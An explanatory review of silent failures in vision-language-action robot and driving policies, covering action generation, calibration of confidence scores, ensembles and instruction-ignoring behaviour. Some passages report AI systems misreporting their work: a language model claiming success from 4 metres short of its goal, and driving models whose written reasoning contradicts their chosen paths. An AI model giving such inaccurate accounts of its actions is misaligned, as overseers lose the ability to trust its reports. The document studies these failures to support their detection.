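# Silent failures in learned control policies: confident but wrong physical actions that raise no error signal

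## How a learned policy turns images and instructions into motion, and what makes a failure silent

A learned control policy is a neural network that moves a machine. It takes in camera images and other sensor readings, often with a written or spoken instruction, and outputs motion commands, such as target positions for the joints of a robot arm or a path for a car to follow. Older robots use a chain of separate programs for this, one to recognise objects, one to plan a path around them and one to follow the path, and engineers can inspect what passes from each program to the next. A learned policy does most or all of this inside one network, whose behaviour comes from recorded examples instead of written rules.

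Such a network can be wrong without anything breaking. For example, a robot arm asked for the red mug may smoothly pick up the blue one instead. The motors have followed their commands, the software has run without an error, and the log may well show a finished task. A silent failure is a wrong physical action like this, or a task wrongly treated as done, when no part of the system signals a problem in time to act on it.

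### One control cycle

Many robot policies that accept instructions are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Their developers start from a vision-language model, a network with earlier training on images and text from the web, and train it further until it puts out robot actions. *SAFE* (2025), which proposes a failure detector for VLAs, gives a compact notation for what happens next. At time step $t$ the policy receives an observation $o_t$: the camera images, the instruction, and the robot's current state, such as its joint positions. It returns

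$$A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}],$$

an action chunk, which holds the commands for the next $H$ time steps. The robot carries out only the first $H'$ of them. At time $t+H'$ the policy computes a fresh chunk from fresh images, and the loop goes on until the task succeeds or time runs out. One complete run of the loop is a rollout.

Carrying out several actions from each chunk saves computing time, but the policy briefly acts without using new images. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) had the small policy SmolVLA carry out ten actions from each chunk before computing another. If someone moves the mug during those ten steps, the arm still heads for where the mug stood in the last image the policy processed.

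The VLA π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, controls two-armed household robots in this way. *π0.5* (2025) reports that the network sends target positions for the arms, grippers and torso, and target speeds for the wheeled base, 50 times a second. Simple controllers drive the hardware towards those targets. There is no trajectory planner or collision detection in between, so the robot attempts whatever the network outputs.

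π0.5 also inserts a step of text. Given a broad command such as "put away the dishes", the network first writes a subtask ("pick up the plate"), and the actions then depend on the observation and the subtask alone. A log of subtasks gives a person something to check, and it would expose the mug error if the text already named the blue mug. If the text names the red mug and the hand goes to the blue one, the log looks perfect.

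### Tokens and flow matching

Language models produce text by picking one token after another from a fixed vocabulary, and a VLA can produce motion in the same way. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, takes one image and an instruction and predicts seven tokens per control step. Three tokens give the hand's change of position, three its change of rotation, and one the state of the gripper (*SCALE*, 2026). To turn motion into tokens, the developers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of each quantity in the training data into 256 equal bins. If that range ran from −2.56 to +2.56 centimetres for sideways motion, each bin would be 0.2 millimetres wide. They overwrote the 256 least used entries in the language model's vocabulary with these bins. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), the model runs at about six steps a second on a high-end consumer graphics card. A variant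 of this approach, π0-FAST, compresses a whole chunk of actions into a token string of varying length.

The other common method is flow matching, which *π0* (2024) brought into this family of models and π0.5 took over. A separate, smaller set of weights, the "action expert", handles the motion. In training, the developers take a demonstrated chunk $a$, draw random noise $\omega$ of the same shape, and mix the two:

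$$a^{\tau,\omega} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1.$$

The network receives the mixture and the observation and learns to predict the difference $\omega - a$, which points from the demonstrated motion toward the noise. At run time there is no demonstrated chunk, so the policy starts from pure noise ($\tau = 0$) and takes ten small steps, each against a newly predicted difference, to produce a chunk it can execute. Different noise can lead to different chunks. With two mugs on the table, one noise sample could lead to a reach to the left and another to a reach to the right, and both reaches would look equally fluent.

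Both methods always produce a motion. All 256 bins stand for movements or gripper positions, and the ten flow-matching steps produce a chunk of actions from any noise and any image. Token outputs come with probabilities, but these may not track success.

An end-to-end driving policy works the same way, but it outputs a planned path for the next few seconds, or steering and speed directly. It usually takes a route instead of an instruction, although *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review, also mentions driving systems that take language, such as LINGO-2. The difference in task matters more for silent failures. When a robot arm finishes picking up a mug, someone can check the result, and the arm can usually freeze without harm. Driving has no such end point until the trip is over, and stopping the car carries its own risks.

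### Copying demonstrations

Developers train most of these policies by imitation. People steer the robot through a task by remote control, a computer records images and commands, and the network learns to reproduce the commands. For a demonstration data set $\mathcal{D}$, an instruction $\ell$ and network weights $\theta$, the objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a,\,o,\,\ell)\sim\mathcal{D}} \big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)\big],$$

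which means: make the demonstrated action as probable as possible, given what the robot saw and what the instruction was. The formula has no term for success. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a review of robot learning, puts it that the loss rewards only fidelity to the demonstrator. It does not record why the demonstrator went to one mug and left the other, and in the first moments of a reach the motions towards two neighbouring mugs can be almost the same.

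The recordings also mostly show tasks going well. OpenVLA learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations. For the last training stage of π0.5, the developers kept only successful robot runs under a length limit. Landeg and Tambe note that such data sets contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. A policy that knocks over a mug is therefore in a situation its training barely covers, and its next actions start from there. When Landeg and Tambe gave three VLAs twice the usual time on LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated household tasks with several steps each, success rose by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points. In most of the failed runs, the policies kept moving but did not recover, even with the extra time.

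*SAFE* cites evaluations in which VLAs succeed in 80 to 90% of runs on tasks they trained on and in 30 to 60% on new ones. A difference between training conditions and conditions of use is called distribution shift, and the objective above does not teach the network to behave differently when this happens.

The recordings contain no action that means "I do not know". Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, trace this to how developers assemble the data. Every demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some data pipelines delete the moments in which the robot stands still. No training sample has holding still as the correct response. In a simulated kitchen where ten different tasks were possible, they gave each of six policies an empty instruction from 200 starting positions. All six moved in every run. Five of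 them completed a task that nobody had requested. The lowest rate among the five was 30.5% of runs, and the rate for π0.5 was 94.0%.

In these tests, the instruction affected which task the robot chose but not whether it moved. When Jang and colleagues asked two versions of Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 for a different task in the same kitchen, the policies completed it in 92% and 96% of runs. When told to "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", the same two policies still started moving every time, and completed some real task in 61% and 73% of runs.

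Adding the missing action through retraining helped only partly. Jang and colleagues retrained GR00T N1.7 three times, replacing 15% of the instructions with empty, neutral or random text and making "hold still" the correct response to those. The retrained policies completed no task in 1,800 runs with such inputs, though in two of the three versions the arm often drifted by five centimetres or more. When a normally worded instruction named an object that was not in the kitchen, all three versions moved in every run and completed some other task in 66 to 70% of runs. They had learned to recognise text that isn't an instruction, which is easier than recognising when an instruction cannot apply. These results come from policies tuned to one simulated kitchen, so the percentages are a poor guide to other settings. It is harder to attribute the total absence of holding still across six policies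 to the kitchen.

Models that write plans in words can at least decline an instruction, but they usually don't unless prompted to. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave such planners 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given, for example because the object was missing or several objects fitted the description. The best model declined to proceed with 39.0% of them, and Google's robotics planner Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 with 16.5%. Better prompting raised Gemini's rate to 93.6%. A similar remedy failed in the kitchen experiment, where Jang and colleagues opened each instruction with a warning to stay still unless a task followed, and none of the six VLAs stopped.

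*Neuro Inspired Robotics* describes recent systems that go beyond pure imitation. Some also train on the policy's own runs, labeled as good or bad, and others use reinforcement learning, which adds a reward for success to the objective. Both methods give a policy some experience of its own mistakes, but only those that developers have collected. A new payload or a worn gripper can still cause new ones.

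### What "silent" means

Engineers of dependable computing have long distinguished signalled failures, in which a mechanism detects wrong output and warns the user, from unsignalled ones, in which no warning comes. They also distinguish wrong content from wrong timing. The blue mug is an unsignalled content failure because the commands arrive on time but are wrong, and nothing warns the user. In this older vocabulary, however, a "silent" failure is one in which the system stops delivering any output, and a "fail-silent" machine is a well-behaved one. In the newer usage, "silent" means that the machine keeps moving and no alarm is raised.

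Road-vehicle engineers have faced the same problem. Their main safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers that arise without such faults. According to its introduction (ISO, 2022), a system can behave dangerously because it fails to perceive its surroundings correctly or copes badly with variations in its sensor input, and these causes are especially relevant where machine learning is used. The standard calls the underlying weakness a "functional insufficiency". The term describes the mug error well, although the standard applies only to road vehicles. It is also broader than silent failure, since a car may detect its own insufficiency and hand over to the driver in time.

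Or offers a formal definition. Or is the founder and chief executive of STATE16, a company in this field, and the review argues for a separate layer that authorises each action before the hardware executes it, so the definition assumes such a layer. Let $\rho_t$ be the layer's decision on the proposed action, for example to authorise or to block. Let $M_t = 1$ if the action would deserve authorisation given the true state of the world, and let $V_t = 1$ if the evidence available at that moment is good enough to act on. A silent failure occurs when $F_t = 1$, where

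$$F_t = \mathbb{1}[\rho_t = \text{authorize}] \cdot \mathbb{1}[(M_t = 0) \lor (V_t = 0)].$$

Under this formula, a failure is silent when the action went ahead and either it was wrong or the evidence for it was too thin. A robot with no authorisation layer in effect authorises everything, so only the second factor matters for it. The $V_t$ term makes the definition broad. If an arm picks up the correct mug based on a blurred image, Or's definition classes that as a silent failure, though everyone else would call it a success. That may be right for a safety audit, but experiments cannot use this definition because they label runs by outcome. The formula also applies to one action at a time, whereas a reach for the wrong mug lasts a second or more, and a warning halfway through would still help. The plainer definition at the start of this section excludes lucky successes and takes timely warnings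 into account.

### Why ordinary checks pass the blue mug

Robots have had safety checks for decades. To see how these checks apply to the two mugs, suppose the mugs have the same shape and weight and stand side by side.

A joint-limit check compares the arm's joint angles and speeds with the range it can tolerate, and reaching for either mug stays well within that range. A collision check detects contact with the table, the walls or the arm itself, but it has to permit contact between the gripper and a mug because grasping requires it. The check could permit contact only with the red mug, but then another program would have to identify the red mug, and that program could also be wrong. Motor monitors detect unusual currents and joints that lag behind their commands, and picking up the blue mug causes neither. A payload check measures a weight consistent with one mug. Each of these checks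 compares the motion with a physical limit. None receives the request as input, so none can detect that the motion doesn't match it. Safety filters, which adjust commands to keep them within set limits, can't detect the mismatch for the same reason.

Other breakdowns look quite different from inside the machine:

| Event | What the system registers | What a bystander sees |
|---|---|---|
| Motor fault | Current or position out of range; the controller stops the arm | A halted arm |
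| Software crash | Commands stop arriving; a timer runs out | A halted arm |
| Fumble | Perhaps a gripper that closes too far, often nothing | A mug on the floor |
| Wrong mug | Nothing out of range | A neat grasp, wrong only to someone who heard the request |

The fumble is a borderline case. A person in the room would notice it, but it can be as silent as the wrong mug if no one is there and the gripper has no sensor.

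How often policies smoothly carry out the wrong action, and how often they fail in physical execution, depends on the test. *APT* (2026), which presents a training method for VLAs, tested π0.5 on several tasks in a row. It failed all 20 attempts, and every failure concerned language rather than physical execution: in 12 it did the wrong subtask or switched at the wrong time, and in 8 the error involved the instructed target. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which used a low-cost arm, found nearly the reverse. There π0.5 misread the scene or task least often of the policies tested but still had many execution failures. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) measures failures like the mug example, in which policies keep going to a familiar target after the instruction has changed to another.

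Physical checks can also fail on their own ground. Or gives the case of a warehouse robot that drives at 1.2 metres a second, needs 0.25 seconds to react and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. With a margin of 0.2 metres it needs

$$d_{\text{stop}} = 1.2 \times 0.25 + \frac{1.2^2}{2 \times 1.6} + 0.2 = 0.95 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. If something blocks the sensors' view and only 0.8 metres are reliably clear, the check should refuse the motion. But if an outdated map shows the aisle as empty, the same arithmetic approves it. Better maps would cure the warehouse case. They would do nothing for the mug, where the robot can have every position right to the millimetre.

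### Three links

A silent failure requires both a wrong chunk, produced when the policy misjudges the scene or the instruction, and safeguards that miss the error, catch it too late or respond to it wrongly. ISO describes a case with this structure, in which a car steers itself on a motorway while the driver must supervise and a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. The car's sensing falls short and it follows a wrong path. The driver is not looking, and the camera, under some other unfavourable condition, does not detect this. Harm requires all of these at once, and different engineering can fix each one.

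Some failures are silent because the feedback does not show whether an action worked. In *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026), the language model Claude Opus 5.5 steered a simulated robot through buildings by following written directions. It failed in 18 of 100 runs, 7 of them because it stopped early with the goal still metres away. The model ended all 18 with its own stop command, so a time limit would not have flagged any of them. The motion command also returned the same confirmation whether or not the robot had moved. When the robot was stuck against a wall, the command still reported that the step was complete, and only a comparison of successive images could have shown that the robot had not moved.

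It is harder to tell from a log whether a warning came too late. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) describes how a run can begin with reasonable motion, drift after the image changes, and become unrecoverable before the actions look obviously wrong. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut OpenVLA's success rate in the paper's simulated tasks from 57% to 17%. In the mug example, how late a warning can come depends on what the arm does next. A warning during the reach delays the task by a second, and after the lift the arm can still put the mug back. Once the arm has poured hot coffee into a mug that someone was using for paint water, even a correct warning is too late to help. An early warning also needs a suitable response. Freezing in place suits the arm, but it could leave a car in the path of the traffic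 behind it.

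## Why the policy's own output gives no reliable warning

The easiest early warning would use something the policy already produces. A token policy such as OpenVLA assigns a probability to every token it outputs. A flow-matching policy such as π0.5 can generate several action chunks for the same image, and a person could check how much they differ. Some models also generate text, which can include doubts or reasons. None of these outputs directly measures the chance that the task will succeed, although they all look like measures of confidence.

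### Token probabilities

For each of the seven numbers in an action, OpenVLA spreads a total probability of 1 over the 256 bins and picks the most probable bin. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, average the seven winning probabilities into one confidence score:

$$c_t = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7} \max_k \, p_{t,k}^{(d)},$$

where $p_{t,k}^{(d)}$ is the probability of bin $k$ for the $d$-th number at time $t$. Training raises the probability of the demonstrated action, so $c_t$ reflects how predictable the demonstrator's next movement is. When the arm is halfway to the blue mug, the next centimetre of the reach is easy to predict, and the score can be high.

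To use such a score as a chance of success, one needs calibration: of all the runs with a confidence of 80%, 80% should succeed. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ runs by confidence into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ and averages the gap between success rate and mean confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{success}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

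Suppose a robot reports 90% confidence in 50 runs and succeeds in 40 of them, then reports 70% in another 50 and succeeds in 25. The gaps between its confidence and its success rate are 0.1 and 0.2, so its ECE, the average gap, is 0.15. A second robot that also succeeded in 65 of 100 runs but reported 65% every time would have an ECE of 0, even though its score would be the same for successes and failures. AUROC measures how well a score separates the two. It is the chance that a detector scores a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first robot's confidence has an AUROC of 0.66 despite its worse calibration, compared with 0.5 for the second.

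Zollo and Zemel tested four token-based VLAs on four LIBERO task sets, and compressed versions of OpenVLA on three of them. They ran 500 simulations for each of the 22 combinations and measured confidence before the robot's first action. ECE ranged from 0.046 to 0.381. OpenVLA had the highest ECE on LIBERO-Long, where 53.2% of runs succeeded and the figures are consistent with an average confidence of about 91%. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, was 0.398, while a constant forecast of 53.2% would have scored better, at 0.249. Models can also be underconfident. NORA succeeded in 96.0% of runs on one task set with an ECE of 0.210, and nearly all of that gap must be underconfidence because confidence cannot exceed 100%.

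For OpenVLA, calibration improved until about halfway through a run and then levelled off or got worse again. Zollo and Zemel attribute the late decline to the score measuring how predictable the next movement is. That movement may be as predictable as before even after an irreversible mistake has reduced the chance of success to zero. In one attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, confidence fell sharply before the gripper touched the bottle, which the robot then knocked over. In another run, confidence fell below the alarm threshold during a grasp, but the attempt succeeded.

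Averaging a policy's confidence over several wordings of an instruction improves calibration somewhat. With 20 paraphrases of each instruction, OpenVLA's ECE on one task set fell from 0.088 to 0.053. The robot still executed the action for the original wording. In the same experiment, a paraphrase changed at least part of the first motion in 57 to 90% of cases, depending on the task set, though usually by a small amount. These results all come from simulation, on tasks the models were specifically trained for, so calibration could well be worse in unfamiliar conditions.

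Two 2026 papers looked at ranking instead, with less encouraging results. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) tested simple summaries of the token probabilities, such as their average or their entropy (how evenly the probability spreads over the options). Across three VLAs, in simulation and on two real arms, AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.63. They also give a reason why even a perfect imitator could have this problem. While an empty gripper moves towards an object, it doesn't matter whether the gripper is open or closed. If demonstrators opened and closed it at random, the policy learns to be unsure about a choice that has no effect on the outcome.

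The probabilities do contain some information, but extracting it takes labelled runs, including failed ones. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a small network $f$ to predict success from the history $h_t$ of probabilities up to time $t$, by minimising

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big(f(h_t) - f(h_{t+1})\big)^2 + \big(f(h_T) - y\big)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. Each prediction has to match the next, and the last has to match the outcome. On tasks outside its training set, this raised AUROC to 0.73 for OpenVLA in simulation, but only to 0.57 for π0-FAST on a real arm.

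Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, changed the policy itself. He paired moments from successful and failed runs of the same task and retrained OpenVLA with the loss

$$\big[\max\big(0,\; 0.2 - c(o^+) + c(o^-)\big)\big]^2,$$

which is zero once confidence in the successful run exceeds confidence in the failed one by 0.2. Before retraining, a score based on the least certain of the seven numbers had an AUROC of 0.45 on 100 test cases, so the failed runs tended to be slightly more confident than the successful ones. After retraining, the same score reached 0.73. Successes fell from 58 to an average of 55 over three retrained versions, a small drop whose cause Godwin could not establish. A simple readout of the unmodified network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, reached 0.64 and left the robot's behaviour untouched. The test was too small to show that retraining is better than that,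 and *VLAConf* (2026) also takes confidence from internal features instead of token probabilities.

### The spread of flow-matching samples

A flow-matching policy does not provide even these probabilities. In training, the network $v_\theta$ receives a mixture $a^{\tau,\omega}$ of a demonstrated chunk $a$ and noise $\omega$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert v_\theta(a^{\tau,\omega}, \tau, o) - (\omega - a)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

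None of the ten steps from noise to motion computes how likely the motion is to succeed. For this reason, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues had to leave π0 out of their tests of action probabilities. With extra computation, one can calculate a chunk's probability density by tracking how the steps stretch and compress the space of possible chunks. But that density would measure only how typical the chunk is of the learned motions. Token probabilities have the same limitation.

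The natural substitute is to start from several noise samples and measure how far the resulting chunks spread. This spread depends on how varied the demonstrated actions are, which also keeps the loss above zero even for an ideal network. If demonstrators acted in several ways in the same situation, different pairs of action $a$ and noise $\omega$ can produce the same mixture, and the network can only learn the average difference. The remaining error is the variance of $\omega - a$ for a given mixture and observation. *VFP* (2025), which proposes a variant of flow matching, uses a similar variance to measure ambiguity, and a high value means that the demonstrations contain several distinct ways of acting.

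Some invented numbers show why this makes a poor alarm. A jug stands between the gripper and the red mug. Half of the demonstrators passed 10 centimetres to the left of it and half 10 centimetres to the right, each with a variation of about 1 centimetre. A policy that has learned this well produces samples with a sideways standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{10^2 + 1^2} \approx 10 \text{ centimetres},$$

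and every one of them reaches the red mug. Now take away the jug and put the blue mug next to the red one. The policy mistakes blue for red, and all its samples end within a centimetre or so of the blue handle. An alarm set at 5 centimetres goes off during the good run and stays quiet during the bad one. Moving the threshold does not help, because the two runs are in the wrong order.

Sample spread can still be useful where failing runs are also erratic, and some detectors compare it with the spread in past successful runs.

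### Varied data and missing data

The jug example involves uncertainty from varied data, which researchers call aleatoric. More demonstrations would not reduce it, since people would keep using both routes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data instead. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a robot's epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about which actions the demonstrations imply in a given situation. If no recording contains a glass mug, the demonstrations provide little information about where to grip one, and a few more recordings could resolve the uncertainty.

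A single network is a poor indicator of uncertainty that comes from missing training data, because its training loss covers only recorded situations. For an image unlike any of them, the loss does not penalise a narrow spread of sampled actions. The network extrapolates, and its samples may agree as closely as they do for a reach that appears often in the training data.

A policy's samples sometimes do change in unfamiliar situations. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) trained a small flow-matching network on two-dimensional actions, where some observations had one type of valid action and others had several. Both ambiguous and new observations disturbed the regular pattern of the sampling process. Similar patterns appeared in π0.5, where failures with unexpected collisions or jitter often involved unfamiliar inputs. A disturbance can therefore mean either that several actions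 are valid or that the situation is unfamiliar. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* makes a similar point about entropy and confidence scores from a single model, which can appear to track missing knowledge without representing it.

An ensemble separates the two. Engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. Where the data settle the answer, the networks should agree, and where data are missing, each may extrapolate in its own way. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the standard formula for the variance of an action $a$, given an observation $x_t$ and training data $\mathcal{D}$:

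$$\text{Var}(a \mid x_t, \mathcal{D}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\text{Var}(a \mid x_t, \theta)\big]}_{\text{varied data}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}(a \mid x_t, \theta)\big]}_{\text{missing data}}.$$

The first term is the average spread within each network, and the second is the disagreement between the networks' average actions. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) adapts the second idea to flow matching by scoring how far the directions predicted by separately trained networks diverge.

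Suppose we sample reaches for the glass mug from five networks, and the average reach from each network ends 8 centimetres left of the centre, 3 centimetres left, at the centre, 4 centimetres right and 7 centimetres right, respectively. The variance of these averages is $(64 + 9 + 0 + 16 + 49)/5 = 27.6$ square centimetres, which gives a standard deviation of 5.3 centimetres, but the samples within each network may vary by only 1 centimetre.

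| Situation | Spread within each network | Disagreement between networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes round the jug | 10 cm | about 0 | Red mug, as asked |
| Glass mug, absent from the data | 1 cm | 5.3 cm | Probably a bad grip |
| Blue mug, same mistake in all five | 1 cm | about 0 | Wrong mug |

The ensemble gets the first two rows right but not the third. If the requested mug stood on the left in nearly all the demonstrations, all five networks may have learned to reach left whatever the instruction. They will then agree on the blue mug when it stands there. Ensembles can detect gaps in the data, but they are much worse at detecting an error that every network learns from a consistent pattern in the data.

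Ensembles also need much more computation and memory. Five copies of OpenVLA need five training runs. At two bytes for each of its 7 billion weights, one copy takes up 14 gigabytes and five take up 70. A graphics card that runs one copy at six steps a second would run five in turn at little more than one step a second. Extra hardware can restore the speed, but it doesn't reduce the training or memory required. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) describes BayesDiff, a less demanding approach from image generation. It keeps one network, treats only the weights of the last layer as uncertain, and carries the resulting variance through the sampling steps. That avoids the extra training runs, but if the earlier layers have already confused the two mugs, every version of the last layer starts from the same error.

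### Confidence stated in words

Most VLAs cannot report in words that they are unsure. Zollo and Zemel note that current VLAs lack the flexible text interface of a language model and should not be expected to answer questions about their own confidence. General-purpose language models that steer a robot directly can report uncertainty, and *Embodied Agents Take Control* examined the closing messages of the 18 runs that Claude Opus 5.5 failed in the paper's simulated buildings.

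In 15 of the 18 closing messages from failed runs, the model wrote that it could not confirm its arrival. In two it admitted that it had not reached the goal, and in one it claimed success from about 4 metres away. The true distances ranged from 3.0 to 34.1 metres, so the model used the same hedge for a near miss and for a stop in a distant part of the building. The paper concludes that stated confidence carries little information in either direction. However, its analysis covers only the failed runs, so it cannot show whether the model hedged much less after its 82 successes. If it did, the closing messages would be a decent warning of failure. Claude Opus 5.5 also classified the messages itself, in a separate run, with no independent human check.

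A stronger objection is that the model wrote these messages as it ended the run, and it had turned back in only three of the 18 runs. In one run it wrote that it had never seen the bathroom it was looking for, but it stopped anyway. A supervisor who read the message could send the robot out again, but a program that waits only for the stop command would record the task as finished.

The interface made matters worse by confirming movements even when the robot was blocked. The doubt a model expresses can be no more reliable than the feedback it receives. Unreported blockages occurred in 10 of the 18 failures and directly caused two of them. In one, the robot stood at the threshold of the goal room and received the same view from step 87 to step 191. On a real four-legged robot, the interface likewise reported the turn the model had requested, so when the robot turned less, the model continued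 with a wrong estimate of its heading.

### Written reasons and the chosen path

Driving models allow a more direct test of how reliably a model's words indicate its actions. Several describe the scene and the intended manoeuvre in a sentence or more before they output a path. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) selected the scenes in which the text specified a move to the left or right, and checked which side the path ended on.

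| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Median sideways gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 scenes (93%) | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

For Nvidia's two Alpamayo models, the stated direction was about as informative as a coin toss. The choice of scenes does not explain the difference, because AutoVLA's stated direction also matched in 66 of 74 cases on the same data set. The test may still be too harsh on small manoeuvres, because a car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend ends up to the right of where it started.

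Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) dealt with this problem in *Drive the Thoughts* by judging 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5 by hand. They set aside 50 whose text was unreliable, usually because it described something the images did not support. In the remaining 100, the path contradicted the text 26 times. This 26% is probably closer to the real rate of contradiction than 54%, though they chose scenes for variety rather than to match everyday traffic.

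A model's text can match its path without determining it. Manalu and colleagues also edited the models' text and had them recompute the path. Rewriting AutoVLA's stated decision shifted its path by an average of 0.20 metres more than a paraphrase did. Deleting the text shifted it by 0.45 metres more, and blanking the cameras changed it by 2.37 metres. AutoVLA's text and paths therefore seem to agree mainly because both follow from the same input. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to the content of its text, with a shift of 0.64 metres, but this was a fifth of the effect of blanking its cameras.

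Further training does not necessarily make a model's written reasoning match its actions more closely. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that reflects how the model reached its decision. They compared Alpamayo models on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning. The models' paths often came closer to those of human drivers while the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

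Contradictions between the text and the planned path are still worth checking for. In the data of Yu and colleagues, 7 of the 26 contradictory paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones. An alarm on every contradiction would have caught 7 of the 9 unsafe paths but also gone off for 19 safe ones. These figures assume that a person has already removed the unreliable texts, which are the harder problem. One such text described Alpamayo as keeping its distance from a vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" that was actually in the next lane. If the planned path slows down for that vehicle, it matches the text, and a check for contradictions misses the error.

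## Following the familiar scene instead of the instruction

A robot arm that takes the blue mug when asked for the red one may have recognised both mugs and received the instruction intact. In many robot data sets, each scene comes with only one task. The image alone is then enough to predict what the demonstrator did, so training does little to make the policy use the instruction.

### Why the words add so little in training

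*APT* expresses this with conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain one thing remains to someone who already knows another. For images $v$, instruction $\ell$ and action $a$,

$$0 \le H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

The difference in the middle measures how much the instruction helps predict the action when the policy already has the image. It cannot exceed the term on the right, the uncertainty about the instruction once the image is known. If every image of a particular table comes with the same instruction, that uncertainty is zero, and a policy that ignores the instruction can fit the demonstrations as well as one that uses it.

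Suppose developers record 100 demonstrations at a table with two mugs, and 98 of them are for the blue mug. At the start of a reach, the remaining uncertainty is

$$-0.98 \log_2 0.98 - 0.02 \log_2 0.02 = 0.14 \text{ bits},$$

compared with 1 bit for an even split. Using the instruction can lower the average training loss by at most that much. Once the arm leans towards one mug, the image itself gives the answer away and the possible gain shrinks further.

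The instructions in robot data are also highly repetitive. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) cites an audit that found fewer than 2% of the instructions in VLA training sets were linguistically unique.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested how well three VLAs perform using the scene alone by removing the instruction from the four standard LIBERO task sets. One of the three was OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA.

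| Policy | Success with instruction | Success without | Without, on LIBERO-Goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

The ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal share one scene, so a policy can't tell them apart without an instruction, and one that always did the same task would score 10%. In the other three sets, the scene often shows which task is intended. π0 depended on the instruction much more than the other two did. An empty instruction is also unfamiliar input, which may cause part of each drop, separately from the missing information. *LangForce* (2026) avoids that problem by training a policy without instructions from the start. That policy succeeded in 44.6% of runs on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the version trained with instructions.

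This is why a standard success rate hides the failure. The usual test pairs each scene with its training instruction, so following either one leads to the same motion. Hou and Zhao point out that if a test asks for $k$ different tasks in the same scene, a policy that ignores language can succeed in at most $1/k$ of the runs. With one task per scene, that limit is 100%. *InstructMove* (2026) therefore requires each test scene to offer two or more plausible goals, exactly one of which fits the instruction. A scene with two mugs and a request for the red one would qualify, provided that the familiar mug is not always the one requested.

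### Changing only the instruction

*Encoded but Not in Control* reports such a test for four policies. Two are VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The other two, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, are "world-action models", which are also trained to predict future video. The simulated test uses LIBERO-Object, which has ten scenes with groceries and a basket. With the original instructions, all four policies put the right item in the basket in at least 98% of runs. The experimenters then kept the scene and the robot's starting position fixed, and replaced the item's name in the instruction with that of another visible item within reach. They repeated the test on a real robot in six scenes.

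| Setting | Policy | Went for requested item | Completed requested task | Went for old item | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
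| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

In most runs the robot completed the old task. A program that only checked whether an item had landed in the basket would record these runs as successes. The policy was trained on this motion, so the motion may also look normal to a detector that learned from successful runs.

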